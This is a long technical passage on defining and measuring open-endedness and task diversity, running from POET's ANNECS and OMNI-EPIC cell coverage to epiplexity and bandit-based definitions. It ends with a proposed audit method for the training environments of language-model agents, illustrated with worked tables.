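Hughes and colleagues make these arguments without reporting an observer's loss for AlphaGo, POET or any other system. The evidence that people win more games after studying AlphaGo is about their skill at Go, but the definition requires that they get better at predicting later versions of the program.

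### Limited time and limited memory

Because no observer can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if it is open-ended for t and T below τ. They estimate a horizon of about one month of training for AdA, an agent trained on a huge space of simulated tasks.

Whether a sequence is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone reading Wikipedia articles in order from simple to complex will occasionally find one more surprising than any before it, and earlier articles will help with later ones. But once the reader's memory is full, each new article pushes out an old one. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, despite having read more, so learnability fails. If the articles were all on a narrow topic such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty would fail first, because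 the reader would soon understand every article.

A sequence can fail to be open-ended because its topic has nothing new left or because the observer has reached the limit of its memory. Anyone who reports that a system has stopped being open-ended would need to try an observer with more memory to find out which.

### Two earlier definitions

Sigaud and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process later produces something new from that observer's perspective. They don't require the observer to learn anything, and they don't define "new".

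Even this weak condition rules out finite sets. If the observer has seen n distinct items by some time, the definition guarantees at least n + 1 later, then n + 2, and so on without limit. An agent that draws its goals from a finite set, however large, therefore can't face an open-ended problem.

Trivial sequences can also meet the condition. Asking an agent to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on is open-ended for an observer who treats every number as new. So is asking a robot to travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. Sigaud and colleagues propose two remedies: having observers demand that new items be substantially or interestingly new, or requiring the process to generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals of one kind. They acknowledge that the new kinds could be trivial too.

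The prediction-based definition handles counting better. An observer who works out the rule "add one" can predict every later goal, so no goal stays harder to predict than the ones before it. Copies of the discount bug with steadily rising prices would fail the definition for the same reason. But this result requires an observer who can work out the rule.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, took a different approach. They looked for what an evolving world needs in order to be open-ended, using an artificial world called Chromaria. Hughes and colleagues summarise the four conditions:

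1. An individual must meet a minimal criterion before it can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

These conditions are useful because someone building a system can check them before running it. POET's original list of obstacle settings, for example, fails something like the fourth condition, while the terrain network in *Enhanced POET* comes closer to meeting it.

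Hughes and colleagues see their learnability condition as a generalisation of the first condition, and their novelty condition as analogous to the second and fourth. The match with the first is loose, because a minimal criterion determines which individuals can reproduce, and a world could enforce one strictly while producing creatures that no observer learns to predict.

### Can anyone measure it?

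Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that a single measure can capture open-endedness. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes their study of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which small programs copy each other and get into an arms race with parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures of evolutionary activity but had to develop new ones for the particular innovations that appeared. They argue that researchers will need to do the same wherever open-endedness is involved.

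*Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) defines novelty relative to a model of the system. It distinguishes three levels of novelty, which Stepney (2025) explains in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. Variation is a new instance of something already in the model. Innovation changes the model, for instance by adding a new type of thing or behaviour. Transformation, which Banzhaf and colleagues originally called emergence, changes the concepts used to build the model.

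Suppose an auditor's model of a curriculum covers only bugs in shop software, described by price, discount rate and program length. The renumbered copy is a variation. The web-shopping task is an innovation, because the model has no way to represent browsing. A task where several agents must negotiate might be a transformation, if the auditor had no concept of other agents.

Stepney argues that an open-ended system must keep producing innovations and transformations, not just endless variation. Such a system will keep moving outside the model that any existing measure relies on, so the measures must change too. She also concludes that many simulations with fixed code can't be open-ended, because the code determines in advance everything they can explore.

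Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes objective once we fix the observer. People can then prove theorems about it or run experiments, for example by testing how well human volunteers predict a system's next artifact. A language model could also judge the artifacts, as in OMNI, or researchers could train a predictor on them as they arrive. Hughes and colleagues add that reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions all approach those of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that favours short programs that explain the data. Nobody can compute that method exactly, though, and two practical observers can disagree for a long time.

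This reply answers the worry that open-endedness is merely subjective, but it only partly answers Stepney and Hickinbotham. The observer's predictions can improve, but its loss stays fixed, and a loss that counts only the features of shop bugs would miss most of what is new about a negotiation task. Fixing the observer makes a claim of open-endedness testable but limits it to what that observer can notice.

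*A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a measure that comes closer to Stepney's concern. López-Díaz and colleagues' "syntactic open-endedness" tests whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate. Endless renumbered copies would fail this test because one template and a random number generator produce them all.

All of these properties concern an infinite future, so a finite experiment can provide evidence for them but can't prove them. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting the new goals an agent discovers over time and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, rather than levelling off. But a curve can look logarithmic for a long time before it levels off, and someone still has to decide which goals count as new.

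### Applying the definition to a training curriculum

Applying Hughes and colleagues' two conditions to a finished list of training tasks goes beyond their paper, but it is a quick way to test whether the definition could help an auditor. Each artifact is one task, in the order in which the agent trained on them. The observer could be a language model that reads the earlier tasks and predicts the later ones.

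**A finite list always fails novelty.** If a curriculum has 1,000 tasks and the observer's model is frozen after the first 100, one of the remaining 900 has the highest expected loss. Novelty requires a harder task to come after it, and none does. A list of ten million varied tasks fails for the same reason as a list of ten copies of one task. Repeating the list forever doesn't help, because the number of distinct tasks is still limited and one of them is the hardest for the frozen model to predict.

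A finite horizon only partly solves this, because the last task before the horizon still needs a successor that is harder to predict. An auditor could instead check whether the frozen model's average loss rises from one block of 100 tasks to the next. Or the auditor could assess the program that generated the tasks, which might be able to produce more. Biologists face a similar problem with life on Earth. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* calls evolution "effectively open-ended" because the biosphere is finite, but the space of possible organisms is so large that new forms show no clear sign of running out.

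**A set of unrelated tasks fails learnability.** If the tasks have nothing in common, seeing the first 500 doesn't help the observer predict the 501st, as with the television switched at random. Real tasks are rarely this unrelated. Most coding and web tasks share a language and a format, and the observer's predictions would improve as it learned these. The improvement would stop once it had learned them, and the strict condition would then fail. A curriculum can therefore fail because its tasks are too different from each other, while an auditor looking for narrow training wants to detect tasks that are too similar.

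**Reordering the same tasks can change the result.** Take four tasks on the online shop's code. Task A involves discounts, B involves discounts and tax, C involves those two and delivery charges, and D involves all three and refunds. Let the observer's loss on a task be the number of these features in the task that the observer hasn't met before.

| Order | After the first task | After the second | After the third |
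|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B: 1, C: 2, D: 3 | C: 1, D: 2 | D: 1 |
| D, C, B, A | C: 0, B: 0, A: 0 | B: 0, A: 0 | A: 0 |

The two curricula contain the same tasks and cover the same features. In the first order, losses are higher for tasks later in the list and fall as the history grows, so both conditions hold until the tasks run out. In the reverse order, the observer meets all four features at once, so every later loss is zero and both conditions fail.

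Randomly shuffling the tasks removes novelty, whatever the tasks are. Averaged over all shuffles, each remaining task is as likely to come next as last, so later tasks are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A developer could also make a mediocre set of tasks look more open-ended by sorting it.

The order of tasks in a curriculum can greatly affect the agent, and the definition may be useful for describing that order. But it has the wrong properties for measuring how varied the tasks are, and Hughes and colleagues themselves note that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage.

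### How much a limited observer can learn

A measure called epiplexity avoids some of these problems because it scores a finite dataset rather than classifying an endless sequence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data from what looks random to that observer.

Let X be the data. Among all programs P that can run within a given time limit and assign probabilities to the data, find the program P* that minimises

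|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part the observer can't predict.

Random noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. A repeating pattern has little of either. High epiplexity requires structure that takes a long program to capture.

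Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's loss on each batch of data when it first sees that batch, subtracts the fully trained network's loss on the same batch, and adds up the differences. If the first losses on four batches are 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, and the final loss on each is 4 bits, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 bits. On noise, the loss would stay at 8 bits throughout, so the estimate would be zero. This method is a heuristic, and its estimates are typically several times higher than those of the more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. The two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

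One experiment used cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they learned the pattern almost at once, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, so you can't tell from a generator's complexity how much an observer can learn from its output.

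A thousand copies of the discount bug should have low epiplexity, because a network would soon learn the shared template and the random prices would add entropy but little structure. A set of unrelated tasks could score high if each has some structure of its own. That makes epiplexity a better measure of variety than the two conditions on a sequence.

Order still matters within each training example. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the board is harder, and the board-first version had both higher entropy and higher epiplexity once the networks had enough computing power. They rearranged each game record, not the sequence of games, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer reorders whole tasks. It does suggest that the same tasks could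 get different scores depending on how somebody writes them down.

An auditor should state the computing budget and compare datasets of equal size, because epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data. Epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not an agent needs it, so the elaborate shop histories that could mislead a model of interestingness could also raise epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues find that epiplexity correlates with performance on unfamiliar tasks, but they say high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance.

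In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) also object to the two conditions, because an agent could keep producing behaviour that is novel and learnable to an observer without getting better at anything. They propose measuring only information that helps the agent earn more reward.

They work with bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't change the situation. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions with an average reward of at least ρ:

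B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with average reward at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the chosen action, and I(θ; A) for their mutual information, which measures how closely the action depends on those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

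This is impossible with a finite number of actions. Identifying the best of eight actions takes at most 3 bits, whatever else the agent learns. Having infinitely many actions isn't enough either if their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. After T attempts, the agent only needs to identify the best of at most T actions, so the average bit-equivalent is at most log₂ T, or about 10 bits after 1,000 attempts and 20 after a million.

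The paper's open-ended example has an endless row of switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number at once. Each switch adds a fixed unknown amount to the reward, and about 84% of these amounts are negative. An agent that considers only the first M switches can't use more than M bits. One that considers all of them at once turns on far too many and performs very badly. An agent that gradually extends the range of switches it considers can keep learning useful things at a steady rate.

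The results resemble those for curricula in that a finite set limits what there is to learn and unrelated items slow progress. But a bandit's actions are not training tasks, and Zhu and Van Roy have not yet extended their definition to environments where one action changes what the agent faces next, as when an agent edits a file or clicks a link.

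## Breadth: measures taken over a whole collection

Breadth measures how much of a space of possible tasks the whole archive covers, whereas a novelty score compares one new environment with those already in the archive. A generator can score well on novelty and badly on breadth if it keeps adding tasks that differ from earlier ones but leaves most of the space empty.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty and learnability in their definition of open-endedness "give no guarantee of coverage". Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Researchers looking for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero found some simple enough for amateur players to learn. Thousands of increasingly strong versions had apparently never explored that part of the game. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a system exploring a broad domain, such as everything one can do on a computer, may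 focus on only a few applications.

### How a chain of novel tasks can stay in one corner

Suppose a generator describes each task by two numbers: how many discount rules the online shop has (at least one) and how many websites the agent must visit. The archive holds ten tasks, with one to ten discount rules and no websites. The generator can change one of these numbers by one, and it adds to the archive the candidate with the highest novelty score, which is the average distance to the five nearest neighbours.

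Adding an eleventh discount rule gives distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the score is 3. Adding a website to the ten-rule task gives distances of 1, √2, √5, √10 and √17, so the score is about 2.39. The generator therefore adds the discount rule. The two scores are the same at every later step, so the generator never adds a website, and each task in the chain is as novel as the last.

If the number of rules had a maximum, the chain would reach it and the generator would have to turn to websites. Novelty search does tend to cover a small, bounded space. In the maze experiment in *BR-NS* (2021), ordinary novelty search with an archive of up to 10,000 behaviours eventually covered the whole behaviour space. Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* finds that simplified versions of the algorithm spread their archive out until it forms an ε-net, a set of points such that everything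 in the space is within ε of at least one of them. The theoretical paper *Novelty search* similarly argues that the algorithm behaves like uniform random search in the long run.

These results also depend on the distance measure. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) found that the search explores with a bias when the distance doesn't fit the local shape of the space. A large enough archive can compensate, but it takes more computation. Adding a score that depends on the space itself instead of on a changing archive greatly improved coverage. Such a score is harder to define for tasks written in language or code, where nobody knows the boundaries of the space or agrees on a distance.

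### ANNECS: counting what a system invents and solves

Wang and colleagues wanted a number that would show whether POET was still inventing anything. They proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if:

1. it passes the minimal criterion, meaning it is neither too hard nor too easy, when tested against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones; and
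2. the system eventually solves it.

Wang and colleagues reason that a system has stopped producing meaningful challenges if the existing agents can already solve everything it generates. The second condition excludes impossible challenges.

Wang and colleagues compared the original POET with Enhanced POET, using the median of five runs. The counts were similar at first, but the original version's flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, with a slight slowdown after 30,000. They attribute the flattening to the original terrain encoding, which allows only a few types of obstacle, and the slowdown to harder courses, whose agents need more training before the algorithm can generate new courses from them. They still expect Enhanced POET's count to flatten eventually, once it has generated every kind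 of course that the robot can physically cross.

The two versions differed in their terrain encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Wang and colleagues also treat the result as support for ANNECS itself, because they expected a limited encoding to run out of novel environments. This check is useful, but it only shows that the count can detect a fairly extreme case.

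Despite its name, ANNECS doesn't measure the distance between environments. Under the original POET's limits, a near-copy on which the best existing agent already scores 250 would meet both conditions as soon as it appeared, because that score is high enough to count the course as solved but not high enough to count it as too easy. POET's novelty ranking makes such copies less likely, but a system without such a ranking could collect many. Each new rule in the chain of discount rules would also add one to the count, as long as the agent could learn to handle it.

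The count depends on the agents as well as the environments. Nasir and colleagues used ANNECS as their main score, with 20 active environments instead of 40. When each agent's network had two hidden layers of 40 units, Enhanced POET's count slowed after about 13,000 iterations. With 20 units per layer, it did much worse, never reaching 80 solved environments. The best version with growing networks kept adding solved environments at a steady rate, though it needed far more simulated trials. All of them used the same kind of terrain generator, so a flattening count can mean either that the generator can't produce anything new or that the agents have reached their limits.

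Nasir and colleagues also tested each method's agents on 60 environments generated by the other methods. Agents from the best version solved 90% of them. A method can't inflate this result by generating easy environments for itself, but the test covers only terrain for a two-legged robot.

### ANNECS-OMNI: adding a judge

Faldor and colleagues object that ANNECS doesn't check whether a new task is interesting. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, adds a third condition, that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with those the system has already solved.

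Across five runs of OMNI-EPIC with trained agents, the full system had a significantly higher count than a version without the task archive and one without the interest checks. Its count was still rising when the runs ended, though the runs were short.

For the full system, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical, because the judge rated every learned task as interesting. This is weak evidence that the tasks were interesting, because OMNI-EPIC had already discarded tasks that a language model rated as uninteresting, and the judge was also a language model. The comparison between versions is more informative, since the full system also scored higher than the other versions on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use a judge. But part of that lead may come from proposing tasks that are easier to learn rather than more interesting. The version without an archive, for example, can't take earlier failures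 into account when it proposes tasks.

### Cell coverage: counting filled squares on a map

Faldor and colleagues measured the variety of OMNI-EPIC's tasks separately, with a method called cell coverage:

1. A text-embedding model turns each task's description and program code into a long list of numbers.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each list to two numbers. It finds the two directions in which the tasks vary most, using the tasks from all the methods under comparison.
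3. A grid divides the resulting map into equal cells, from the lowest to the highest value on each axis. The main analysis used 50 divisions per axis.
4. The score is the number of cells that contain at least one task.

Three long runs of OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than three runs of each of the two reduced versions. The result was the same with 10, 20, 30 or 40 divisions. OMNI-EPIC also filled more cells in the shorter runs with trained agents, but the differences weren't always significant.

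The statistical evidence from the long runs is weaker than it looks. Faldor and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two groups. With three runs in each group, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the ranks, so an exact one-sided test on one score per run can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. The reported value must come from an approximation or from several scores per run. The long runs also trained no agents, so they measure only the variety of what the system proposed.

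Two tasks that differ only in a direction PCA discards will land in the same cell, so the difference doesn't affect the score. One unusual task can also change the score for all the others, because the lowest and highest values set the edges of the grid. For example, if one axis has ten divisions and ten tasks sit at positions 0 through 9, each task fills its own division and the score is 10. Adding a task at position 99 makes the divisions 11 times as wide. The first ten tasks then all fall into one division, and the score drops to 2 even though the collection has become more varied.

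Cell coverage also depends on the size of the cells. With a single cell, every collection scores 1. With extremely small cells, only exact duplicates share a cell, so cell coverage becomes a count of distinct tasks. Testing several grid sizes, as Faldor and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

### POET's test: how far is the nearest solved course?

The original POET experiments used a measure that starts from the space of possible courses instead of from the courses POET generated. The researchers drew 3,000 courses at random, 1,000 from each of the three difficulty levels. For each one, they found the distance to the nearest course that POET had created and solved, then added up the distances:

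coverage gap = the sum, over all 3,000 sampled courses s, of the smallest distance from s to any solved course

A smaller total means better coverage. Adding a near-copy of an existing course barely lowers the total, because it brings few sampled courses closer to the collection. Regions that POET never explored make the total larger.

The researchers used this test to compare POET with and without transfer, which copies agents between courses. POET with transfer covered the space significantly better, with a reported p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. A test comparing whole runs could not produce a p-value that small from three runs of each version, so this test must have treated the 3,000 distances as separate observations, although they all depend on the same few runs. The p-value is therefore strong evidence that these runs differed, but much weaker evidence that new runs would differ in the same way.

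This test needs a space that can be sampled. The original courses were easy to sample because a few numbers describe each one. Random settings may also produce courses that no robot could cross, and the test counts these as gaps in coverage like any others. The choice of 1,000 courses per level also matters, because it gives a third of the weight to extremely challenging courses, none of which POET solved without transfer.

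### One task becomes twenty

An invented curriculum has ten tasks, including the coding task and the web-shopping task. The tasks fall in ten different cells of a map and together require eight skills. The developer replaces the coding task with 20 reworded versions, which have different settings, such as a bookshop or a bakery, but the same bug and the same fix. Most versions land in the original cell, while a few with unusual vocabulary land in two neighbouring cells. In this example, an agent that can fix one version can fix them all.

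The table also includes a different change, in which the developer adds one task about the same online shop. In this task, the code fails when two customers buy the last item at the same moment, and finding the cause takes a skill that no other task requires. The new task's text is so similar to the coding task's that both are in the same cell.

| Curriculum | Tasks | ANNECS | Filled cells | Skills |
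|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten tasks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Twenty rewordings, all added at once | 29 | 29 | 12 | 8 |
| Twenty rewordings, 19 added after the agent masters the first | 29 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Original tasks plus the simultaneous purchase | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The rewordings almost triple the number of tasks and raise cell coverage by a fifth, but add no skills. Their effect on ANNECS depends on when they arrive. If all 20 arrive together, while the agent still finds the bug moderately hard, they all count. If the agent masters the first before the other 19 arrive, those 19 are too easy to count. A good judge of interestingness would keep ANNECS-OMNI at 10 in both cases. The simultaneous purchase adds a skill but doesn't change cell coverage.

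Another way to deal with rewordings is to merge them before counting. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (2026) looks for the largest subset of tasks that contains no redundant ones, with a redundancy threshold of 0.8. If the measure of redundancy recognised the rewordings, this subset would have ten tasks before and after the change. The paper divides the subset's size by the total number of tasks to get the Maximum Independent Ratio, which would fall from 100% to 10/29, or about 34%. The ratio detects padding well but doesn't measure breadth, since two unrelated tasks would also score 100%. The subset's size is more useful for measuring breadth, and the paper also measures how much the subset grows when new tasks are added to an existing set.

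### The space behind each number

Each measure compares a collection with something, and a different choice of comparison can reverse the result.

| Measure | What it compares the collection with | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| ANNECS | The abilities of the agents in the same run | Stronger agents, or a different order of tasks |
| ANNECS-OMNI | Those abilities, and a language model's view of the solved tasks | A different model or prompt |
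| Cell coverage | The two main directions of variation in the text and code of all the compared tasks | Another method's tasks, an outlier, or the grid size |
| POET's sampled courses | Every course that the obstacle settings can describe | A new obstacle setting, or a wider range |
| Largest subset without redundant tasks | The other tasks in the collection | The similarity measure or threshold |

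POET's test is the only one in the table that uses a space defined independently of what the system generated, but the researchers still chose that space. If they had added ceiling height as a setting, a run that covered the original space well would have covered only one edge of the larger one.

Percentages can hide this choice. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business tasks for language-model agents, reports that one training run used 7.4% of its 43,300 tasks but 53.5% of its 4,326 environments. The second figure is higher almost entirely because of how the tasks are grouped. Each environment has about ten tasks, so a random 7.4% of tasks would reach about 1 − 0.926¹⁰, or 54%, of the environments. Both percentages are also measured against the generator's own output, so they can't show which kinds of business task it never produces.

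An alternative is to list in advance the features that should vary. *Tev* (2026) does this with a covering array, a set of environments chosen so that every pair of values from two different features appears in at least one environment. It repeatedly adds whichever environment covers the most missing pairs, and counts only environments that have passed its quality checks. Suppose there are four subject areas, three tools and two lengths. These give 24 combinations and 26 pairs of values, and 12 environments can cover every pair. Anyone can check the coverage, and rewording an environment doesn't raise it. But those 12 environments leave half of the combinations untried, and the measure can't detect a lack of variety in a feature that isn't listed.

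## Could these measures audit the training of language-model agents?

Suppose a developer announces that its agent trained on 10,000 environments, and somebody outside the company wants to know how varied they were. Li and colleagues find that some developers filter out tasks whose text is too similar, while others track which kinds of tools, websites and operations their environments cover, but an outsider needs more than these checks for an audit.

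Two auditors who examine the same environments should get about the same figure, but many measures make this difficult because they depend on a model that someone has to choose. The Vendi score, for example, converts the similarities between n items into an effective number of different items, from 1 if they are all identical to n if they have nothing in common. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that the score depends on the model that turns each item into numbers, so systems can be compared only when their scores use the same model.

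The auditor also has to state which space of environments the figure refers to. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) reports that people use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, or building worlds with new rules. A developer that only collected ten times as many attempts at one benchmark could therefore claim to have scaled its environments tenfold.

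The figure should be hard to inflate. *SPADE* cites a finding by Ivison that task generators learn to exploit explicit rewards for diversity, another example of Goodhart's law. The figure should also be informative to people who haven't seen the environments, ideally by predicting how well the agent will do on tasks it never trained on.

### How an audit might work

One possible design combines POET's rank-based distance, the outcome variance p(1 − p), and a language model's judgement of interest:

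1. The auditor draws, say, 200 environments at random from the training logs, in proportion to how often the agent trained on each. The developer has no say in the choice.
2. The auditor picks the reference agents, a fixed group of models that will attempt every environment.
3. Each reference agent makes the same number of attempts at each environment, and the auditor puts the success rates in a table. Hidden tests check the successes where possible, because a faulty grader would distort every later step.
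4. The auditor calculates the PATA-EC distance between each pair of environments, which compares how they rank the agents. Pairs below a fixed distance count as repeats.
5. The auditor measures p(1 − p) for the developer's own model, using checkpoints (saved copies) from several points in training. If an environment stays near zero throughout, the auditor sets it aside and reports it separately.
6. A language model reads each pair of task descriptions and judges whether an agent that has learned one would find anything worth learning in the other. It answers in both directions, and the pair counts as a repeat only if both answers are no.
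7. The auditor joins repeats into groups and counts the groups twice. For the lower count, a pair is a repeat if either the distance or the language model marks it as one. For the higher count, both must agree.

The groups depend on the size of the sample but not on the order of the list. A kind of environment that makes up 1% of training has about a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, so auditors should compare developers only on samples of equal size.

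The choice of reference agents matters most. They need different strengths, like the specialists in a POET run. They shouldn't have trained on the environments being audited, because an agent that had memorised them would rank first for that reason alone. The agents should stay the same between audits; otherwise the distances will change even when the environments haven't. Auditors could keep some of the agents secret so that developers can't design environments to suit them.

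Specialists trained from the same starting model are good candidates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, tested three agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B. WebExplorer specialises in web research and SWE-Dev in software, while the agent from *EnvScaler* (2026) trained in automatically generated tool environments. Their success rates (%) on three benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | WebExplorer | SWE-Dev | EnvScaler |
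|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (GAIA) | 50.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 7.0 | 19.5 | 11.5 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 17.8 | 14.2 | 56.6 |

Each of the three agents comes first on a different benchmark. The agents rank in opposite orders on web research and software repair, so the PATA-EC distance between those two benchmarks is 1.41, the largest possible with three agents. The medical records benchmark is 0.71 from web research and 1.22 from software repair.

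### Six environments and five agents

Now take six invented environments with one task each. Four are the discount bug, its renumbered copy, the task with contradictory tests, and the rental site. The simultaneous purchase is a bug in the same shop that appears only when two customers buy the last item at once. In the spreadsheet task, the agent must find out why a company's invoices don't add up. Five reference agents have these success rates (%):

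| Environment | A | B | C | D | E | Distance from the discount bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Renumbered copy | 88 | 73 | 48 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Contradictory tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Rental site | 25 | 60 | 40 | 85 | 10 | 1.06 |
| Simultaneous purchase | 30 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 45 | 1.17 |
| Spreadsheet | 95 | 80 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 0 |

Two neighbours in the ranking can easily swap places by chance, which gives a distance of 0.35, so the auditor treats any pair closer than 0.4 as repeats. The measures then group the environments differently:

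| Measure | Environments it joins | Environments it leaves separate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text | Discount bug, copy, contradictory tests, simultaneous purchase | Rental site; spreadsheet |
| Rank distance | Discount bug, copy, spreadsheet | Contradictory tests; rental site; simultaneous purchase |
| Language model | Discount bug, copy | Contradictory tests; rental site; simultaneous purchase; spreadsheet |

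The developer's model never passes the contradictory tests, so the auditor sets that environment aside. Otherwise, it would count as new under both the rank distance and the language model. The five remaining environments form three groups by the lower count and four by the higher count. They teach four skills, so the higher count is right in this case. The lower count is wrong because the reference agents happen to rank the same way on spreadsheets as on the discount bug.

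Text similarity also gives three groups once the contradictory tests are removed, but different ones. It groups the simultaneous purchase with the discount bug and keeps the spreadsheet separate. Auditors should therefore publish the groups as well as how many there are.

The lower count is harder to inflate because a copy would have to count as new on both measures. Renaming commands might change the ranking but probably not the language model's judgment, while adding an elaborate backstory might change the judgment but not the ranking.

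The example treats the success rates as exact. If two agents' true rates are 50% and 55%, their measured rates will be in the wrong order about a third of the time with 20 attempts each, and about 7% of the time with 400 each. The auditor can repeat the grouping on random samples of the recorded attempts and report how often each group stays together.

A count of groups also ignores their size, so an agent that spent nearly all its training on copies of one task could get the same count as one that divided its time evenly. The Vendi score does take size into account. It equals

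exp(−[λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …])

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, each λ is simply one group's share of the environments. For the lower count's groups, which contain three, one and one environments, the score is about 2.6. With 97 more copies of the discount bug, the count is still three but the score falls to about 1.1. *SPADE*'s diversity figures are Vendi scores divided by the number of environments, and the full system's was 0.68.

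### When the strongest agent always wins

The spreadsheet error might be typical. If the reference agents differ mainly in overall strength, even unrelated environments will have a distance of zero.

Language models do seem to differ largely in this way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the main component explained 90% of the variation in a core set of five benchmarks. Much of this variation may reflect model size, since *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the main component of benchmark scores will act as a proxy for it.

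But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, though its correlations could rest on as few as five models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used five components to explain about 97% of the variation across 32 benchmarks, so a single ranking of models would miss some of the differences.

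Agents can also rank in the same order when the work changes. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared three agents in a full simulated company and in smaller environments built for each task. In the full company, the agents needed about 10 to 12 more tool calls and found the relevant evidence less often. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5% there and 85.8% in the smaller environments, Grok 4.6 65.3% and 78.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.7% and 66.7%. The overall ranking was the same in both, so the PATA-EC distance between the two settings would be zero, even though the full company required much more searching.

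One remedy is to subtract each agent's usual performance before ranking. Suppose three agents have average success rates of 80%, 60% and 40% over many environments. They score 90%, 60% and 40% in one environment and 80%, 60% and 50% in another. The order is the same in both, but the strongest agent does unusually well in the first and the weakest in the second. This correction relies on small differences, so it needs many attempts. At a success rate of 50%, reducing the standard error to 2.5 percentage points takes about 400 attempts.

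Auditors can also test the reference agents on environments that people agree are unrelated, along with some obvious copies. If the agents can't tell the unrelated environments apart, auditors need different agents.

A more direct check is to test whether training on one environment can replace training on another. Zhu and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six text puzzles and tested it on all six. Training on a puzzle about rotating a grid of numbers raised the success rate on a spiral-reading puzzle from 76.2% to 93.0%, while training on the spiral puzzle itself raised it to 93.7%. For practical purposes, these two puzzles are interchangeable as training environments. Training on Sudoku slightly lowered the score on tic-tac-toe questions. Because this test needs a separate training run for every environment, it would be practical only for a small sample, which an auditor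 could use to check the groups produced by less demanding measures.

### Ties and timing

The reference agents tie both on an environment that none of them can solve and on one that all of them have mastered, so the PATA-EC distance between the two is zero. A hundred unrelated unsolved environments would also count as one group. Such ties occur in practice. In *AutoEnv* (2025), one environment stayed at 0% under every learning method the researchers tried, while another ranged from 52% to 88%. An auditor should report how many environments ended in ties and leave those environments out of the rank-based groups.

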